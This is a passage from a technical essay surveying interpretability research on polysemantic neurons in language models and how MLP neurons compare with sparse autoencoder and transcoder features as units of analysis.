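Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing begins to respond to something closely related, and later to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two seemingly unrelated triggers, though each step between them was small. In the retrained copies of the original InceptionV1, he followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them begin responding to related things in the same way.

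Under superposition, a network could pack its features in many almost equally good ways, so two networks that differ only in their random starting weights should usually pair different features in a neuron. If neurons instead grow by association, as recursive generalization proposes, the same pairs should appear more often than by chance, and checkpoints from the middle of training should show the intermediate steps. Cammarata's observations are of the kind recursive generalization predicts, but a count over randomly chosen neurons would make them more convincing.

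Whether there is a reason that a neuron responds to "do it yourself" matters more for some purposes than for others. A reason would greatly help a researcher trying to understand the response, but someone using the neuron to detect the letters "iy" would get the same false alarms either way.

### An estimate for Qwen3-32B

In current language models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive. The MLP blocks of Qwen and Llama calculate it as a product of two numbers, the "gate" and the "up" value:

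a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here *h* is the vector the block reads, and *g* and *u* are two of the neuron's weight vectors. When g·h is clearly positive, the gate is open and *a* has the same sign as u·h. When g·h is negative, SiLU gives a negative number no lower than −0.28, so the neuron usually has little effect. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, while a negative one subtracts it. The two signs can therefore serve different functions, and Cammarata counts them separately as the neuron's two "poles".

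He and his colleagues estimate from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2% to 4% are not yet understood. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The estimate would be lower for whole neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have a different job at each pole. A researcher can still read such a neuron by setting one threshold for positive activations and another for negative ones, as with the colour unit in code (b).

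Cammarata warns against taking the figures too literally. They vary with the layer, with how strong an activation must be to count, and with what is treated as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. He included a number because early reviewers of the essay felt lost without one.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata at Goodfire tried to make "one job" more precise in their study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They describe a neuron mainly by what it does in the network, and only secondarily by how similar the texts that activate it are. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, which together form a subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits from many firings, and each cluster is a "mode" of the neuron.

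Passages that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the same neurons are involved before and after, while passages on similar topics can belong to different modes. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. The others have only a few important modes. For example, one neuron mainly has to do with Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

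Modes are a better test than a rater's impression of the top passages because they reflect how the network uses the neuron. But if later neurons distinguish the Colorado mode from the tornado mode, they must also depend on other neurons, since this one can change only the size and sign of the vector it adds. In that case, "tornado" isn't focal on the neuron, even though each of its modes is easy to describe.

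Tracing circuits has its own problems. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons like those Cammarata's essay uses as illustrations. The study tested every subset of such a group, in language models from three families, and found that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour. It also found that setting a neuron to zero gave completely different results from resampling, which replaces the neuron's activation with the one from another input, even when both methods were applied to the same neurons.

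Setting a neuron to zero and resampling it can easily give different results, because resampling, like the averages that Arora and colleagues used, preserves whatever all the inputs have in common. A neuron whose activation is 2 on every question could appear essential when it is set to zero and irrelevant when it is resampled. A description of what a neuron does in a circuit should therefore include how the researchers intervened.

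### Testing the written descriptions

Tigges and colleagues' written descriptions were 95% accurate in a comparison with random text, but even a vague description could pass that test. One published description is of a neuron that fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the phrase is about wealth inequality, but the description "percent signs" would probably have passed too. A harder test would use near misses, such as "1%" in a recipe, or an article about inequality that never uses the phrase.

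In a second, stricter test, the researchers removed a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and had a language model estimate the missing activations token by token from the description alone. When the neuron was strongly active, putting these estimates back into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A vague description would do badly on this test, because the estimates would activate the neuron at the wrong tokens or by the wrong amount.

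The 73% is measured against the most that could be restored, which may be less than the full damage from removing a neuron. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be restored, recovering 73% would lower the loss by about 0.006 and leave about 40% of the original damage. The result also covers only strong activations (above the 97th percentile for positive activations and below the third for negative ones), but neurons have most of their effect there. Within that range, the test gives better evidence than the 95% figure does that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

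### What a neuron adds to the output

Another way to judge a neuron is by its effect. Its output vector is fixed, so it may have a consistent effect even if many different things activate it. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with a tool they call the J-lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

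The choice of evidence matters a lot for the neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it alone, and an automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". It adds the name when its activation is negative, since the gate is open only for negative activations.

The 1% figure is therefore consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It means that what neurons contribute is rarely a mixture, and their contributions are what matter for steering a model or explaining a particular answer. Detecting a topic still depends on what activates the neuron. The "John" neuron would be a poor detector of religious texts because it would also respond to questions about the password cracker.

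Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the same vector means different things in different layers. If it did, a neuron could have one effect on the next layer and an unrelated one ten layers later. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A label for a neuron's output is therefore usually valid for more than one of the layers that read from the residual stream.

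Cammarata describes a similar case, a neuron that responds to the Titanic. An analysis tool reported that the neuron also fired in several unrelated contexts. In many of these, the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

### Weak activations

Most of the recent findings concern strong activations, and neurons look less selective when weaker ones are included. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, and CLIP's Trump neuron responds weakly to hats with his slogan. In Cammarata's experience, including weaker activations mostly adds related things. When he looked more closely at a few small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

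How a study treats weak activations can explain part of the gap between 1.7% and 90%. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in 1,000, always for the same concept, and otherwise fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Strong firings contribute about 0.001 × 5² = 0.025 to the variance, and the fluctuations contribute 0.3² = 0.09. An explanation that predicts every strong firing perfectly would still capture only about

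0.025 / (0.025 + 0.09) ≈ 22%

of the variance on ordinary text. By the standard of more than 50%, the neuron is unexplained, but by Cammarata's it has one main job. A score based on passages that activate the neuron strongly would be higher, so the choice of text also matters. The models and the explainers changed between the two estimates as well, which makes it impossible to say how much neurons themselves have improved.

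One reason to ignore weak activations is that models mostly seem to work without them, as the experiments with sparsity showed. But a small average loss can hide important exceptions. The SoLU activation function is a reason for caution, because it made strong activations cleaner while the network probably still stored other features at low strength.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, offer a reason to look at activations of every size. In several language models, they found that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept were consistently polysemantic. But different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes. The activations for each concept often followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the curves overlapped very little. Changing a neuron only when its activation was in the range for the target concept did much less damage to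 other concepts than switching the neuron off altogether.

If this holds generally, a single neuron can make several concepts fairly focal, provided the reader uses a range and not just a threshold. How well this works depends on how common each concept is. Suppose activations average 2 for concept X and 4 for concept Y, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cutoff of 3 classifies 97.7% of each correctly. But if X is 1,000 times as common as Y, about 23 X activations will exceed the cutoff for every Y activation that does. Raising the cutoff to 4 makes about 94% of the detections correct but misses half of the cases of Y. Haider and colleagues measured the ranges for particular concepts, and text about anything else could fall into the same ranges.

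Whether the network itself distinguishes these ranges is a separate question. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. So later layers can respond to the size of a signal as well as its direction. But Hewitt trained the vector to have this effect, so the experiment doesn't show that neurons normally pass information this way.

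### What counts as one thing, and who decides

"One main job with related offshoots" is a flexible standard. It covers MAGA hats and Trump, or steam engines and the Titanic, but a judge could stretch it to cover citations and dialogue, since both report what someone else said. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron seems monosemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept. Judging by circuits instead of topics helps, but the researcher still has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to belong to the same mode.

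A blind comparison would show how readily the judges find connections. They could look at pairs of passages, some from one neuron and some from two, without knowing which were which. If they found a plausible connection in most of the mixed pairs, a 90% rate of related jobs would mean little. Such controls are worth including because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its units, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

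A neuron can also get a high automatic interpretability score while responding to a mixture of things. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting polysemantic neurons into narrower subunits, includes three examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M-IT. One neuron responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Their automatic interpretability scores were 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93, so the third scored highest despite responding to two very different kinds of text. The method divided the neurons into 24, 19 and 24 subunits, and those the researchers examined responded to more specific patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology. These examples come from a very small model and don't show how common such neurons are in larger ones.

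inneratom-ai, whose reply measured how many neurons models need per token, has announced a labelling study that may soon provide an independent test of the 90% estimate.

The reply by testingthewaters proposes instead that an explanation should tell people more about what a model will do than they would learn from reading the prompt. The description of the "1%" neuron may fail this test in ordinary cases, because anyone can see the phrase in the text. The "John" neuron could pass if it became active before the model had written the name and let a researcher predict the answer.

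Other researchers doubt that clearer neurons would change much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

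Hilton's percentage is hard to check, but it can be consistent with Cammarata's, because labelling a neuron is only a small part of explaining a model. For example, a researcher could accurately describe each neuron that performs addition in Llama as responding to numbers in a repeating pattern and still not know how the model adds, since that depends on how the patterns combine. Cammarata replies that if the parts are legible, researchers can at least study such combinations directly, without first training a second network. He agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

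## Neurons compared with learned features

When a feature is distributed over a network's own units, a researcher can look for new axes on which it becomes focal. A probe trained on labelled examples finds one such axis at a time. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn thousands at once without labels, because their training rewards describing each activation vector with only a few axes. Recent comparisons have found that these learned axes have a smaller and less consistent advantage over neurons than many researchers had assumed.

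### How learned axes work

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of *z* has a row of W_enc, which determines when the entry is active, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

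L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. In the standard design, as *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes it, every decoder column has a fixed length. Otherwise, the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule, such as TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest entries. Autoencoders for language models often have 16,000 to a million entries, of which typically 20 to 200 are active on a token.

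Suppose a layer has three neurons and four topics come up, one at a time. "Red" activates all three neurons, but each neuron also responds to another topic. An autoencoder with four entries can separate them:

| Topic | Neurons | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2) | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | ReLU(h₂ − h₁) | ReLU(h₃ − h₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
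| Hospitals | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chess | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decoder column for the red entry is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has length 1, and multiplying it by 3 reconstructs (2, 2, 1). The other three columns each point along one neuron, so all the reconstructions are exact. No single neuron identifies red, because each has the same value for red and for its other topic. A linear probe needs two neurons to identify red but only one learned entry, so the dimension count falls from 2 to 1.

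The red entry is worth having because it lowers the penalty. The other three entries could rebuild (2, 2, 1) without it, but their activations would add up to 5 instead of 3. The arrangement also works only if the topics rarely occur together. If trains, hospitals and chess all came up at once and their activations added, the neurons would again be at 2, 2 and 1, and no method could tell the combination from red.

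Shabalin and Piotrowski found a real case much like this one. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and none dedicated to red. Some learned entries combine two to four neurons and respond only to red.

Those entries belonged to a transcoder, which has the same two steps as an autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output vector from its input vector. Its entries therefore describe what the block computes, while an autoencoder's entries describe what a vector contains. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) points out that an MLP block already has this form. Its neurons correspond to the entries, W₁ to the encoder and W₂ to the decoder, so researchers can run the same tests on neurons as on learned entries.

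### Whether one entry is enough

SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders, includes sparse probing with one, two or five entries, which it selects by their difference in average activation. The 35 yes-or-no tasks include identifying a person's profession from a biography, the language of a text and the topic of a news story.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all the autoencoders did significantly better than a probe on the same number of residual stream units, which scored 0.65. Residual stream units are a weak baseline because they are only slightly better than random directions. MLP neurons are a stronger one, and Ye and colleagues compared them with autoencoders trained on the MLP block's output, using a middle layer of each of two models.

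| Units available to the probe | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder entries | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder entries | 0.854 | – |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Neurons, keeping only the ten strongest per token | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The autoencoder outscores neurons by 0.019 in Gemma and 0.003 in Llama, although in both models it has more entries than there are neurons. The random models also score well, presumably because a few telltale words are enough for many of the tasks. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons lowers the score more than switching from autoencoder entries to neurons does. Weaker activations therefore help a probe recognise a topic, even though removing them leaves a model's own predictions mostly unchanged.

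Transcoders don't consistently do better than autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports sparse-probing scores for three layers of Gemma 2 2B, and the autoencoder scored higher in each, by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points.

### Comparison with ordinary probes

A researcher who only wants a classifier can also train a probe on the raw activations. If autoencoders make features focal, a probe on their entries should do better than one on raw activations when labels are scarce because, by Ng's theorem, a classifier with few relevant inputs needs few examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text.

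Their autoencoder probes were linear classifiers with an L1 penalty on 16 or 128 entries. The alternatives were five standard methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression. For each task, the researchers used validation data to pick the best method, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Comparing the two results shows what the autoencoder adds to the other methods.

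With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't improve the average score with fewer examples, even as few as two, or when one class was much rarer than the other. Compared directly with logistic regression, an autoencoder probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse when the type of text changed.

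This autoencoder has a focal representation of the English phrase "living room" but not of the concept. One entry detected the phrase in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test passages into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the entry was not active on the French phrase at all.

A single entry did have an advantage on one task, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample of the task's data set. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, a classifier based on one entry matched the majority vote more often than logistic regression did. A classifier with one input has little capacity to fit labelling errors. But logistic regression had also flagged many of the suspicious sentences, so finding the problem didn't require an autoencoder.

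These results are stronger evidence about usefulness than about focality. A probe on the raw activations can use information the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so it can perform better even when one entry carries most of a feature.

### Concepts that break over several entries

Giving an autoencoder more entries doesn't necessarily make a given feature more focal. The autoencoder tends to replace a general entry with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A probe for the general concept then needs all of them, as with the separate neurons for different kinds of capitalised text in larger Pythia models. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of entries from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstructions improved and individual entries became easier to describe, but most autoencoder designs scored worse at isolating a chosen concept.

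Absorption is a less obvious problem. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose the network represents the two as directions *m* and *p*, at right angles and each of length 1. A passage about pigs then produces *m* + *p*, and one about any other mammal produces *m* alone. The natural solution has an entry for each direction, and both are active on pigs:

1 × m + 1 × p,  with a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ

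The autoencoder can instead point the pig entry along *m* + *p* and turn the mammal entry off whenever pigs come up. With a decoder column of length 1, the pig entry needs an activation of √2:

√2 × (m + p)/√2,  with a penalty of λ × √2 ≈ 1.41λ

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favors it. The mammal entry now means "mammal, except pig". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that, across a family of solutions running from no absorption to full absorption, the reconstruction stays perfect while the penalty keeps falling.

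If the mammal entry fails only on pigs, and pigs make up 5% of the mammals in a collection, its recall is still 95%, and a dimension count with a lenient threshold would not reveal the problem. If the entries for dogs, cats and horses have also absorbed the mammal feature, the general entry may cover only rare species, and a probe needs a separate entry for each common one. The gaps can also be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe how an entry for words that start with S could fire on most of these words but not on a few, for no apparent reason.

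The Matryoshka autoencoder reduces the problem by requiring shorter versions of the list to reconstruct the vector on their own. The first entries then have to stay general, because the specific ones aren't always available. The Matryoshka design had the best absorption scores of the seven designs in SAEBench, and its scores got only slightly worse as the list grew.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, absorption was 0.087 and 0.097 for the autoencoders and close to zero for neurons, which were trained without a sparsity penalty. But the randomly initialised models also scored below 0.01, so low absorption doesn't show that units are meaningful.

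### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If an autoencoder's entries reflect what a model has learned, they should look much worse when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled entry, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages had activated the entry.

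In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that random models scored above chance because they still give the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find entries for individual words, which are easy to describe.

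In later layers of the trained models, an entry's activations were spread over more distinct tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while entries in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description score didn't reflect this difference.

Sparse probing distinguishes a trained model from a random one better. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on both a randomly initialized Pythia-1B and the trained version, and the autoencoders from the trained model scored significantly higher on sparse probing. On the random model, autoencoder entries did about as well as raw residual stream values, or worse. A good sparse-probing score is therefore better evidence of learned features than a good description score.

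Even sparse probing can give high scores to an autoencoder that has learned little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model but restricted the autoencoder, either by fixing its encoder or decoder at random values or by keeping its decoder close to its random starting values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, and the descriptions of their features scored 0.87, against 0.90. The version that kept the decoder close to its starting values required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) This restriction is fairly loose, because a direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at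 right angles to it.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose features they knew. They packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features.

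This test was hard because the features interfered strongly with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so the interference from 20 active features is typically √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, almost half the size of a feature's own signal. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and may be less crowded. The result still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right axes, and that the features it misses are likely to be the rare ones, which are also the least likely to have their own neuron.

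### Learned entries that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the entries of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLP blocks they imitate. To do this, they needed an input direction for each neuron. When the gate value g·h is large, the gate's nonlinear function hardly changes it, so the neuron's activation is approximately its product with the up value u·h:

(g·h)(u·h) = ¼ [((g + u)·h)² − ((g − u)·h)²]

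When the gate is open, the activation is strongly positive if *h* has a large positive component along g + u, and strongly negative if it has one along g − u. The neuron's strong positive and negative activations therefore correspond to different input directions.

They call a transcoder entry a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron, usually with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these matches aren't due to chance. The table shows how common neuron features are two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

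| Model | Share of entries | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The second column is much higher because neuron features fire over ten times as often as other entries on average. Part of the trend arises because all four transcoders have about 262,000 entries, while the number of neurons per layer grows from 6,912 to 21,504, so the larger models have more neurons to copy. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers, and almost absent from those of Gemma 3 4B. The copies aren't exact. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, as if it were the same neuron with a higher threshold.

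Neuron features, the entries that copy single neurons, are also the most likely to reappear in a second transcoder trained from a different random start. In transcoders with 32,000 entries, about 94% of neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with about 9% of other entries. With a million entries, the figures were about 91% and 1%. But around half of the 22,000 entries that reappeared in the largest transcoder were not neuron features, so some stable structure doesn't correspond to single neurons.

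An entry that appears in only one run could still be real, since two runs might learn different parts of a larger set of features. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder's output and the original block's output change when the input changes slightly, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. For one transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, agreement was about 0.3 with all entries, about the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the others. The other entries therefore help predict the block's output but contribute little to matching how it responds to small input changes.

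Very different sets of axes can also fit the data equally well, so a low loss is no reason to prefer one set over another. From a random start, 11% of a transcoder's encoder directions ended up with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron. When training started from neuron directions instead, the share was 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster.

### Where each does better

On the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, single neurons in Gemma 3 4B had an average AUC of 0.877, against 0.849 for single transcoder entries. Neurons were clearly ahead on 70 tasks and transcoders on 18. In Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.883 and 0.843. With 16 units per probe, the gap shrank to 0.012 in Gemma and 0.014 in Llama. Some of the neurons' lead may come from weak activations, which a transcoder sets to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the neurons in this test as sparsified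 in one place and dense in another. The difference seems to matter, since Ye and colleagues saw a drop with ten neurons per token.

Transcoders reconstruct a block's output better than neurons do. If only the strongest neurons of Gemma 3 4B stay on, the error is larger than the variance of the output. But once the researchers had trained a linear correction for the sparsified output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the reconstruction was still worse. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for predictions. The comparison is slightly biased towards neurons, because training the correction took the model's predictions into account. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features, which also suggests that neurons can be competitive with learned features.

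Learned entries also work better than neurons for very specific concepts, such as the two-word phrases that neurons failed to detect on ordinary text, and for moderate activations. In one test, a language model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to assign a new passage to the correct unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder entries when all the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages covered the whole range.

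### A test with people

Most of these comparisons rely on automatic scores. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 481 participants to test whether people understand neurons or learned directions better in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Some participants saw only neurons, and the others saw only learned directions.

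In the first experiment, participants could sometimes work out the answer from the subject of the images, for instance by ruling out a monkey, without recognising the pattern. The researchers therefore matched the contrasting images by subject in the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
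| VGG16, matched subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the differences in accuracy are larger than they look. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for about 52% of the ResNet50 neurons in the matched experiment and about 70% of the learned directions. ResNet50's learned directions were also significantly easier to understand than VGG16's, but its neurons were not. The learned directions in ResNet50 had a lower average Hoyer score than those in VGG16, 0.40 against 0.45, which means they were spread over more neurons.

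Colin and colleagues found their directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative entries, rather than with a sparse autoencoder. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, extracted ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. This is a good way to find the main pattern behind one neuron's responses, but it doesn't test a set of directions meant to describe the whole layer. The advantage of learned directions also grew in deeper layers. In language models, however, transcoders copy neurons mostly in the later layers, so the result may not carry over.

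### Choosing a basis

With enough labels for the feature, an ordinary probe on the whole layer is the best starting point for detection. Without labels, MLP neurons are the easier choice in the later layers of a language model. They need no training, they don't change with the random seed of a second network, and a transcoder would largely copy them anyway. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 of the strongest neurons per token, but for a probe, keeping the weaker activations too is safer.

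Learned entries are more useful than neurons for early layers, specific phrases and concepts that several polysemantic neurons share, such as "red" in Gemma. They are also the natural choice for the residual stream, where individual units are poor places to look for features. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many entries as the block has neurons. For a broad category, though, more entries increase the risk of splitting and absorption, so a Matryoshka design is safer. Before relying on an entry, a researcher should check that it reappears in a second training run.
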